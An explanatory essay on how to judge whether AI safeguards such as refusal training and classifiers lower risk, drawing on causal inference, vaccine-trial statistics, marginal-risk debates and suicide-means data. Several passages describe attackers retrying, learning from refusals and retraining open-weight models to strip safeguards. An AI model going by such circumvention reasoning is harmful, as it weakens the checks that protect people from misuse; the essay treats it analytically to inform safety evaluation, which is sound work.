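# How to judge whether an AI safety measure reduces risk when it only lowers the chance of harm

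## What does it mean for a safety measure to lower a risk?

An AI safety measure is anything people do to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with building a weapon, or run a classifier, a second model that scores each conversation and blocks answers that look dangerous. The developer can also sell its strongest model only to vetted customers, and governments can pass laws. Measures built into or around a deployed model to stop harmful use, such as refusal training and classifiers, are called safeguards.

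Hardly any AI safety measure makes a harm impossible. Some wordings of a harmful request get past refusal training, and a classifier that catches most dangerous answers still misses a few. People who defend a measure therefore tend to claim only that it lowers the risk. This is hard to check, because the harm can still happen after a measure has lowered its risk, and nothing may go wrong for years under a useless measure. Medical researchers faced the same difficulty long before AI developers did, since some vaccinated people catch the disease and many unvaccinated people never do. Much of the vocabulary for dealing with this comes from statisticians and epidemiologists.

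Risk has two parts, the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million in a year and a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Many people would not treat the two as equal, especially if the losses were lives, so it is often better to keep probability and severity separate. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a toxin lowers the probability of a poisoning, while a stock of antidote lowers its severity. A probability also needs a population and a period. For example, "a 1% risk of misuse" is unclear unless it specifies whether the risk is per account or per company, and over how long.

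The causal effect of a measure on a risk is the probability of harm with the measure minus the probability of harm without it, for the same system over the same period. A before-and-after comparison can give a different answer. If a company adds a filter in March and counts more misuse in April, the filter may still have lowered the risk, because the service may have gained users and the count might have been even higher without the filter. The size of the effect also depends on the chosen baseline, such as no filter at all or last year's filter.

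### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make this comparison exact with the idea of potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives a compact account of it, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit, meaning whatever the measure acts on: a patient, a user account, or a chatbot service over one year. Write t for the treatment (the measure is in force) and c for the control (it is not). Each unit u has two potential outcomes, Yt(u) and Yc(u), which are what would happen to it under t and what would happen to it under c. The causal effect on that unit is the difference:

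effect on u = Yt(u) − Yc(u)

Let Y be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. An effect of −1 means that the measure prevented a harm, and +1 means that it caused one. An effect of 0 means either that the harm would have happened with or without the measure, or that it would not have happened in either case.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her test score at the end shows how she did on the new programme, but nobody can observe the score she would have got on the old one. Similarly, a company that ran its chatbot with a filter all year has no record of what would have happened that year without it.

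A harm that occurs despite a safety measure does not show that the measure failed to lower the risk. Imagine 1,000 similar chatbot services, of which 20 would suffer a serious misuse within a year without a filter and 10 would with one. The filter halves the risk, but 10 services still have an incident, and no single incident reveals that reduction. An incident can still be a good reason to doubt a claim that the risk was one in a million. A single service without an incident is also weak evidence about the filter, because 990 services have no incident with it and 980 would have had none anyway. It is harder to determine whether the filter prevented harm in a particular service than whether it lowers the risk.

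Holland describes a scientific and a statistical solution to the problem. The scientific solution assumes that the unit behaves the same way each time. For example, someone who flicks a light switch on and off can reasonably believe they have seen both outcomes for the room if the light responds the same way at different times and the first flick doesn't affect the result of the next. Holland stresses that no one can prove such assumptions, only make them plausible.

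Testing a filter on a language model is unusually close to testing a light switch. A tester can send the same prompt to the same copy of the model with the filter off and then on, clearing the conversation in between. The answers vary randomly, but repeated runs average this out. These tests measure the filter's effect on the model's answers, but the harm happens later, through a person. The tester can't reset that person between trials, because someone who has met a refusal knows more about what the filter blocks.

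The statistical solution is to look at the average causal effect over a population, which is the average of Yt minus the average of Yc, instead of the effect on a single unit. Some units can supply information about Yt and others about Yc. When Y is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, its average is the probability of harm, so the average causal effect is the same difference in probabilities as above. Saying that a measure lowers a risk means that this effect is negative.

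Holland warns that if effects vary a lot between units, the average effect may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about, however carefully they estimate it. Park and Zhou (2025) give an example from language models in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*. Adding an instruction to answer in a politically neutral tone changes the output markedly if the earlier part of the prompt was about politics, and hardly at all otherwise. A figure averaged over all prompts would describe neither case well. An average would also poorly describe the effect of a weapons filter that makes no difference to nearly every user and a large difference to a handful.

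### Observing and intervening

A causal effect is defined by what happens when someone imposes or withholds a measure. Data often show only what happened where the measure was already in force and where it wasn't. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, uses different notation for the two. P(harm | measure) is the probability of harm among cases where the measure happens to be in force, and P(harm | do(measure)) is the probability of harm when someone imposes it.

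In an example invented by Park and Zhou, travellers may buy insurance, and an uninsured traveller who has an accident pays 1,000 Swiss francs. If everyone had to travel without insurance, 1.5% would pay that sum. Among those who choose to go without it, the rate is about 1.3%, calculated from Park and Zhou's figures. The rates differ because people who choose to go without insurance are a different mix from travellers as a whole. In the example, they have fewer accidents even on equally dangerous trips.

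The gap can be large enough to reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI company puts a strict filter on the 1,000 accounts it finds most suspicious and leaves 100,000 other accounts alone. Over a month it finds misuse in 30 of the filtered accounts (3%) and in 100 of the others (0.1%). Misuse is thirty times as common where the filter is on. But suppose the suspicious accounts would have had a rate of 6% without the filter. Then the filter halved it, and the raw comparison hides this because the two groups were never alike. The observed difference is the sum of two terms:

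+2.9 points = −3 points (the filter's effect on the suspicious accounts) + 5.9 points (how much worse those accounts were to begin with)

Holland derives a sum of this form assuming that the effect is the same on every unit, but the arithmetic also holds for the effect on the treated units, which is used here. The second term is a problem because whatever made the company suspicious was a confounder: it influenced both which accounts got the filter and which went on to misuse the model. Analysts can adjust only for confounders they have measured, so they cannot adjust for a moderator's unrecorded hunch.

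Randomisation deals with the second term. The company could toss a coin for each of the 1,000 suspicious accounts, so that about 500 get the filter and 500 do not. Because the coin toss is unrelated to anyone's intentions, the two groups will be alike on average, even in respects that no one thought to measure. The difference in their misuse rates therefore estimates the effect of the filter. The coin toss makes the treatment a unit gets unrelated to its potential outcomes, which Holland calls independence.

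Even with independent assignment, the measured difference depends partly on chance. With the rates above, the company would expect about 15 cases of misuse among the filtered accounts and 30 among the rest, a difference of 3 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.6 points. The coin toss also doesn't correct for a person who holds an account in each group and moves to the unfiltered one, because the filter on the first account then changes what happens on the second.

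### Absolute and relative risk reduction

Once we are justified in interpreting two probabilities causally, we can express the difference between them in several ways. *Causal analysis of absolute and relative risk reductions* (Meder, Wu and Rebitschek, 2025) explains the main ones using the trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. In that trial, 162 of 18,325 people in the placebo group (0.88%) got Covid-19, compared with 8 of 18,198 (0.04%) in the vaccine group.

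The absolute risk reduction is the probability of harm without the measure minus the probability with it:

0.88% − 0.04% = 0.84 percentage points

The relative risk reduction is the absolute one divided by the probability without the measure:

0.84 / 0.88 = about 95%

This second figure is the "95% efficacy" that newspapers reported. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* gives it a statistical uncertainty range of 90.3% to 97.6%. The residual risk is the risk that remains with the measure in place, here 0.04%. It reflects eight people who caught the disease after vaccination, and their cases are not proof that the vaccine does not work.

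A third figure, the number needed to treat, is 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction. For the vaccine it is 1 / 0.0084, or about 119, so on average 119 people had to be vaccinated for one fewer of them to fall ill during the trial. This number depends on how long the trial followed people. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) reports that when regulators first authorised the vaccine, there were no data beyond two months after vaccination. Over a longer period more of the placebo group would have fallen ill, so the absolute reduction would have grown and the number needed to treat would have shrunk, even if the vaccine's relative effect had stayed the same.

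The same relative reduction in risk can correspond to very different absolute reductions. Meder and colleagues point out that a 50% reduction may mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. For the gravest AI harms, the difference between the relative and absolute figures can be extreme. If one account in a million would lead to a catastrophe, a filter that removes 95% of that risk lowers it by less than one in a million per account, and a developer would have to filter about 1,050,000 accounts to prevent one catastrophe. That may be well worth doing, because severity also matters. But a trial would be infeasible, because researchers would need 162 million accounts without the filter to count 162 harms in the control group, as the vaccine trial did.

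Relative figures are usually larger than absolute ones, so they can make a benefit look bigger than it is. Guidelines for medical trials ask researchers to report both. Meder and colleagues cite research in which laypeople preferred seeing the two underlying risks, with and without treatment, to any single summary. Reporting both risks would also be sensible for safeguards, because a reader can calculate every other figure from "0.88% without, 0.04% with" but none of them from "95%" alone.

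### Two measures of causal strength

Psychologists who study how people learn about causes also have two well-known measures of a cause's strength. Delta-P is the probability of the effect when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. Causal power, proposed by the psychologist Patricia Cheng, is the probability that the cause would produce or prevent the effect if no other influence were at work. For a preventive cause, it is calculated by dividing the size of delta-P by the probability of the effect when the cause is absent.

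Meder and colleagues show that these measures are equivalent to the medical ones. The absolute risk reduction is delta-P with the sign reversed, and the relative risk reduction is causal power for a cause that prevents. This equivalence is purely formal, so it does not turn a confounded comparison into a causal one. As they note, whether a causal reading is justified depends on how the data were produced. The equivalence is useful because each measure of causal strength comes with a model of how causes combine. Anyone who applies a risk reduction in a new setting is therefore relying, knowingly or not, on one of those models.

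In both models there is a background cause, which stands for all the ways of catching the disease. It produces the harm with probability w, the risk without the measure. Under delta-P, the measure subtracts a fixed amount from w:

risk with the measure = w − absolute reduction

Under causal power, the harm happens if the background cause would bring it about and the measure fails to block it. If the measure blocks with probability q, and whether it succeeds is independent of the background cause, the two probabilities multiply:

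risk with the measure = w × (1 − q)

Solving this for q gives the relative risk reduction. The two formulas agree in the trial because the number in each comes from the trial, but they give different results as soon as w changes.

### Carrying a result to a different starting risk

Meder and colleagues consider a hypothetical group of health workers who are more exposed to the virus and have a 10% risk of infection without the vaccine. Of 1,000 such workers, 100 would be infected if unvaccinated. Applying the trial's relative reduction gives a vaccinated risk of 10% × 0.05, or 0.5%, which is 5 infected workers. Applying the same trial's absolute reduction gives 10% − 0.84%, or 9.16%, which is about 92.

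| Risk without the vaccine | Forecast from the relative reduction | Forecast from the absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −0.84% |
| 0.88% (the trial) | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.16% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 29.16% |
| 100% | 5% | 99.16% |

The negative probability in the first row is impossible, and the result is negative whenever the new starting risk is smaller than the absolute reduction from the trial. The last row describes an experiment in which every volunteer would catch the virus without the vaccine. The middle column is far more believable for a vaccine.

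In their preprint, *Causal Analysis of Absolute and Relative Risk Reductions*, Meder, Wu and Rebitschek concluded from this that absolute reductions are inadequate for applying an effect to new settings. In the published version, they are rightly more careful and write that the better measure depends on the mechanism, and that an absolute reduction may apply better to new settings where a treatment shifts the risk by a constant amount. An AI safeguard can do this if a harm has several routes and the safeguard closes only one. If the safeguard lowers a 2% risk by 1 percentage point, and the risk without it rises to 10% entirely through a route it does not affect, the absolute reduction stays at 1 point while the relative reduction drops from 50% to 10%.

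The choice matters because decisions depend on absolute effects. A developer wants to know how many harms a safeguard will prevent among its own users. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* accepts this point about decisions but adds that the absolute effect for the people in question is seldom available directly. Someone has to infer it, and it always depends on those people's starting risk. The natural way to infer it is to multiply the relative reduction from a trial by the local starting risk. For the health workers, that gives a reduction of 9.5 percentage points and a number needed to treat of about 11 instead of 119.

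The procedure works only if the independence in the second formula holds and q is the same in the new setting as in the old. This independence is different from the kind a coin toss secures, and even a perfect trial does not guarantee it. The measure must block the same share of would-be harms however many there are and whatever causes them. For the vaccine, this is plausible over short periods, though Meder and colleagues note that efficacy may vary with age. For a filter, it is plausible if the starting risk rises because more people of the same sort make the same sort of request. It is much less plausible if the risk rises because skilled attackers have taken an interest, since they are the most likely to get through.

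An adversary can also break the assumption by trying again. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries once gets through 5% of the time, but one who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once, and one who tries fifty times has about a 92% chance. If all of these attackers would have succeeded on the first try without the filter, it reduces the chance of success by 95% for a single attempt, but by only about 60% over ten attempts and 8% over fifty. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal which wording to avoid and can pass a successful prompt on to others, so later attempts may succeed more than 5% of the time. Developers can make repeated attempts harder, for instance by closing an account after several blocked requests.

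Attackers can study a filter and choose the attempts it will miss, so q depends on how much they want the result and how long they have had to work on the filter. A virus also changes under pressure, but it does not study the vaccine and pick the people in whom it fails. If the starting risk rose to 10% and adaptation cut the relative reduction from 95% to 50%, the residual risk would be 5%, ten times the 0.5% expected from a 95% reduction.

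## Compared with what should the measure be judged?

Even a filter that attackers never get past may prevent little harm, because attackers may not need the filtered model. Someone who wants to write malicious software can use another company's chatbot, download a model that has no filter, or learn from books and forums. Each of these is another route to the same harm. How much a measure lowers the total risk depends on how likely the harm is through the routes it leaves open.

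### Steps in series and routes in parallel

The steps of a single route are in series, so all of them have to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance someone attempts a poisoning this year, a 40% chance that person gets working instructions from a chatbot, and a 50% chance they then make and use the toxin. The chance of a poisoning by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. A filter that cuts the middle step from 40% to 4% cuts the whole route to 1%. A 90% reduction in any one step reduces the route by 90% if the other probabilities stay the same. They may not, because the skilled attackers who are most likely to get past a filter are also the most likely to succeed at making the toxin.

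*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its risk models by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every tactic in the attack works, and the damage from a successful attack. To find the routes to harm, engineers often draw a fault tree, which starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a failed component, and works forward to its possible consequences.

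Routes are in parallel when any one of them is enough. If two independent routes have probabilities a and b, the harm fails to happen only if both routes fail, so its probability is:

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the filter cuts a from 10% to 1%. If there is no other route, b is 0 and the filter lowers the total risk by 90%. If b is 20%, the same cut in a lowers the total only from 28% to 20.8%, a reduction of about 26%.

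| Risk through the other route (b) | Total without the filter | Total with the filter | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 90% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.95% | 8.55 points | 59% |
| 20% | 28% | 20.8% | 7.2 points | 26% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 4.5 points | 8% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0% |

The absolute reduction is 9 points multiplied by (1 − b), where b is the chance that the other route succeeds, because the filter makes a difference only when that route would have failed. The reduction therefore stays close to 9 points only while b is small.

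Independence is often a poor assumption here, since a determined and capable person might succeed by either route. If b is still 20% and the other route would work in every case where the chatbot route works, the total risk is 20% with or without the filter, so the filter achieves nothing. If b is 20% but the two routes never work in the same case, the filter lowers the total from 30% to 21%, the full 9 points. The formula also holds b fixed, but some blocked attackers will switch to the other route. This is called displacement, and it shrinks the effect further.

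### When closing one route changes nothing

A harm is overdetermined when more causes are present than are needed to produce it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines over a career. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would have caused the disease anyway.

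Each company is right about its own effect. If one mine had protected the worker, four exposures would have remained, and if three had, two would have remained, still enough to cause the disease. The four precautions are identical, but when they are added one at a time, the first three have no effect and the fourth prevents the disease. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and under that test no company is responsible. Williams and colleagues point out that courts in some jurisdictions drop the test in such cases and hold every company liable.

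A finding that a safeguard has no effect on total risk therefore applies only to current conditions. The safeguard could become very valuable once someone closes the other routes to harm.

### Four baselines for one safeguard

For a self-driving taxi, the obvious baseline is a human driver. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) cites a San Francisco comparison in which Cruise's driverless taxis had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail taxis. A language model that someone might misuse has no equally obvious baseline, and researchers and developers use several.

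One baseline is a world without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from cyberattackers who make no significant use of AI, then estimates the marginal risk, which is the risk added when all of them use it fully. Another baseline is a person with an internet connection but no chatbot. This is the usual baseline in trials of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools. People who test safeguards tend to compare the protected model with the same model unprotected. A developer can also compare its model with other models people can already get.

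Suppose 3% of a group of would-be attackers would succeed in a world without AI. With today's internet but no chatbot, 4% would succeed, because people have put AI-written guides and tools online. If the attackers could use a new model and no other, 12% would succeed without safeguards and 5% with them. But a rival's model is already available, and 10% would succeed with it.

| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Change with the unprotected model | Change with the protected model |
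|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | +9 points | +2 points |
| Internet only | 4% | +8 points | +1 point |
| The same model unprotected | 12% | 0 | −7 points |
| Other available models | 10% | +2 points | 0 |

In the last row, attackers who find the new model protected go to the rival's model, and 10% succeed as before. So the developer could truthfully report that its protected model adds 2 points of risk, adds 1 point, removes 7 points or adds nothing.

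The effect of the safeguards is the difference between the last two columns. It is 7 points in each of the first three rows, because subtracting the same baseline from both versions leaves the gap unchanged. It is only 2 points in the last row, where attackers have another route. A developer that tests its model in isolation will measure the 7 points, even if the safeguards prevent only 2 points of harm in the world.

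Measuring either quantity requires results for both versions of the model. A 5% success rate could come from strong safeguards on a dangerous model or from useless safeguards on a fairly harmless one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues for publishing both results for this reason, and reports that leading companies rarely evaluate both versions.

The last row of the table also assumes that attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may have heard only of the most famous chatbot, or may lack the hardware to run a downloaded model. If only half of the attackers would switch, 7.5% would succeed against the protected model, and the safeguards would lower the success rate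 by 4.5 percentage points instead of 2.

For many accidents, a rival's weak safeguards hardly reduce the benefit of a developer's own. Someone whom one chatbot persuades to stop their medication would not necessarily have got the same advice elsewhere, so a safeguard against such advice still reduces harm even if competitors are careless. Williams and colleagues note that harms of this sort grow with the number of people exposed. Similarly, they note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control over an AI system, two such models have a chance of about 2%.

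### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk became a central idea in AI policy through a dispute about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer who releases such a model cannot take it back or see what people do with it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Researchers had shown that open models could produce phishing emails or accurate information about dangerous pathogens. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open models added to what people could already do with a web search or a closed model, which is available only through the developer's service.

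The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

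They also worked through two cases. In the first, attackers who look for flaws in software already had automated tools, and so did defenders. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk to be low. They judged it to be considerable in the second case, fake sexual images of real people. Although Photoshop and face-swapping tools had existed for years, and users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women, open image models let people without any skill produce pictures of a specific person. There were documented victims, and the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, so nobody could stop their spread.

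The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is now outdated. It rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations, and its safeguards blocked neither. An analyst would have to repeat the six steps with current models before calling the marginal risk low, though these results don't establish that it is now high.

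Changes after a release can also make a comparison out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open model with existing tools, but warns that the comparison at release does not show how much harm the model could do later, because users can weaken its protections with further training. It proposes deciding in advance which conditions should trigger a new evaluation.

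Developers of closed models have adopted the idea for a different purpose. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

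That reasoning is sound if the other model gives attackers the same help, but developers will struggle to establish this. They already find it hard to assess their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Competitors may also keep some of their safeguards secret. Microsoft considers currently available open-weight models in its risk assessments, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for making its assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

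### Can total risk climb step by step?

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object that when new models are compared with existing ones, the baseline rises with every release. Each new model may add little to the risk from its predecessors, so a developer can justify releasing it, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. They warn that this could easily lead to exponential growth in total AI risk.

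Total risk would grow exponentially if a rule allowed each release to raise it by a fixed percentage. Suppose the total starts at 2% a year and regulators permit any release that raises it by at most 10% of its current level. After twenty releases that each use the full allowance, the total is 2% × 1.1²⁰, or about 13.5% a year, and no developer has broken the rule. Comparing the total with a fixed baseline, such as the world before these models, would show the rise of about 11.5 percentage points.

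Raman and colleagues add that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, which nobody can do with an open one. A closed model is therefore a poor baseline for an open release, because the open model would remain a route to harm even if the closed one were withdrawn.

The best reply is that marginal risk measures what one release or safeguard changes, and the mistake is to also use it to decide how much total risk to accept. If ten equally capable models are already on the internet, withholding an eleventh prevents little misuse, and using a fixed baseline doesn't change that. A limit on total risk can address its rise. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers disclose which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

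Other industries have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. It also describes a purely comparative rule in European transport regulation, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because GAMAB permits no increase, it does not let risk build up the way a rule that permits a small increase each time does.

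The reply is persuasive only if someone can estimate the total risk and act on it. Williams and colleagues note that total risk is generally harder to measure than marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. No single developer controls the total risk either. Until a regulator or a group of developers takes responsibility for it, Raman and colleagues have a strong objection to using comparisons with existing models as the only test for a release.

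### How long a closed model's safeguard keeps its effect

When a developer puts safeguards on the world's most capable model, attackers have no equal substitute until somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same things. The lag between closed and open models therefore gives a rough idea of how long the safeguards keep most of their effect against misuse.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this lag for cyberattack skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The research organisation Epoch AI has since put the lag at six to seven months for a newer open model, GLM-5.3, in an October 2026 entry in its *Open-weight models*.

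The lag is shorter on Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many capability tests: Epoch found an average of four months since January 2026. Such figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade the models' performance.

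Suppose a closed model stays in service for two years, and its safeguards would prevent one serious misuse a month while attackers had no substitute. If an open model caught up after six months and the effect ended at once, the safeguards would prevent six cases rather than 24. In practice the effect would fade more slowly, because some attackers would not know about the open model or could not run it.

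A developer that protects each new model also renews the delay with every release, so attackers would always lack the capabilities that closed models had gained in roughly the last half-year. This delay can permanently prevent harm from cyberattacks if defenders use it to find and fix the flaws that the next open model will help attackers exploit. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. Where no defence is being developed, a delay mostly postpones the harm.

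### Credit when two developers need each other

Some safeguards have no effect on total risk unless several developers adopt them. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 safety framework that certain measures protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models. The risk of a certain attack is 10% a year if at least one model is unprotected, because attackers will use an unprotected model. If both are protected, the risk is 2%. How much does A's safeguard reduce the risk?

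The unilateral answer compares the world with and without A's safeguard while B's behaviour stays the same. A's safeguard does not reduce the risk if B has none, but reduces it by 8 points if B has one. The same is true of B's safeguard, so when both are in place, adding the two figures gives 16 points, twice the actual reduction. The joint answer treats the two safeguards as a single measure that reduces the risk by 8 points.

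If someone has to divide the 8 points between A and B, a standard method is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the developers adopting their safeguards one after the other, records how much each adds when its turn comes, and averages over all possible orders. Writing v for the reduction achieved by a set of safeguards, A's share is:

share of A = ½ × v(A alone) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B alone)]

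Here A gets ½ × 0 + ½ × (8 − 0), or 4 points, and B also gets 4. The shares always add up to the joint reduction, but they can differ. If A's safeguard had reduced the risk by 2 points on its own and B's had not reduced it at all, A would get 5 points and B would get 3.

A Shapley share divides credit and does not predict what would happen if a developer withdrew its safeguard. If A did so in the original example, the risk would rise by 8 points, not 4. A developer deciding alone needs the unilateral figure, which depends on what it expects the other to do. If both care enough about the 8 points to pay for safeguards, each has a reason to keep its own while the other does, but neither has a reason to be the first to adopt one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in their risk estimates, each may behave recklessly partly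 because it expects the others to. A regulator that can bind both developers should use the joint figure.

The gap between these answers can grow as more developers join. The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It argues that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagreed, using an example with three developers and independent chances of 80%. If 80% is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three. The third adds 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total, although its Shapley share is a third of the total, or 33 points. Each developer could correctly argue that stopping alone would lower the risk by only 3.2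 points, even though it would fall by the full 99.2 points if all three agreed to stop.

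## Do people's reactions cancel part of the gain?

People's reactions can shrink the effect of a safety measure in two ways: displacement and risk compensation, in which people use a system more often or less carefully because the measure makes it seem safer. Both are part of the measure's causal effect, because neither would have happened without it, but a test that only counts blocked requests doesn't measure them.

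### How much of the effect displacement removes

The direct effect of a measure is the harm it prevents on the route it protects. Let s be the share of blocked people who switch to another route. Let r be the switchers' success rate on the new route, divided by the success rate that all the blocked people would have had on the old one. Then:

net effect = direct effect × (1 − s × r)

Suppose a safeguard stops 80 would-be fraudsters from using a chatbot, and 20% of them would have succeeded with it. The direct effect is 16 frauds prevented. But half of the 80 switch to another chatbot, where 10% succeed, so they commit 4 frauds. Here s is 0.5 and r is 10% / 20%, also 0.5, so the net effect is 16 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 12 frauds prevented.

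If s × r reaches 1, people's reactions cancel the whole gain, and above 1 the measure does harm. For example, if all 80 fraudsters moved to a tool with which 30% succeeded, they would commit 24 frauds instead of 16. This could happen if they only looked for a better tool after the first one refused them.

The formula is easy to misuse because the people who switch are seldom typical. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90 casual users, 10% of whom would have caused a harm, and 10 determined users, 90% of whom would have. Each group would have caused 9 harms. If 10% of the casual users and 90% of the determined ones switch, and they succeed as often as before, the 18 switchers cause 9 harms, so the safeguard keeps only half of its effect. An analyst who assumed that r was 1 would conclude that it keeps 82%, because 18 of the 100 people switched. That estimate is too high because the users most likely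 to cause harm are also the most likely to switch.

### Coal gas and suicide in Britain

The best-known data on displacement come from suicide prevention. British homes once used coal gas, which contained a lethal amount of carbon monoxide and was a common means of suicide. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide or switched to natural gas. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) analysed suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 and found that gas suicides fell markedly in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. He thought a simple causal explanation was likely, and argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such changes.

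Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, contains the yearly counts for England and Wales from 1964 to 1973, the last year provisional. Added up by method, they give:

| Suicides | 1964 | 1973 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas | 2,089 | 143 | −1,946 |
| All other methods | 3,403 | 3,678 | +275 |
| Total | 5,492 | 3,821 | −1,671 |

If the whole rise in deaths by other methods were displacement, s × r would be 275 / 1,946, or about 0.14, and 86% of the direct effect would have remained. But nobody knows how many people would have died by other methods if the gas had stayed toxic. Displacement was larger than 14% if that number would have fallen, and smaller if it would have risen anyway.

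The estimate also depends on the years and figures an analyst uses. The counts above show suicides by other methods rising by 8%, whereas Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, put the rise in England and Wales at 28%. Some later accounts omit the rise. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes a 30% decline in British suicides without compensatory increases in other methods, but Kreitman had reported that suicides by other methods "in general increased", markedly in some groups.

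*Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000) re-analysed the figures from 1950 to 1975 and found that drug overdoses partly offset the gain among women and younger men. Among older men overdoses rose only slightly, although doctors prescribed barbiturates and tricyclic antidepressants to them more often than to younger men. The study concludes that an alternative has to be both available and acceptable to people before they switch to it.

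In several other countries, total suicides rose after the gas became safer. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while the total rose from about 66 to 86. Suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million, two and a half times the fall in gas suicides. People switching from gas cannot plausibly account for all of that increase, so something else must have raised the rate.

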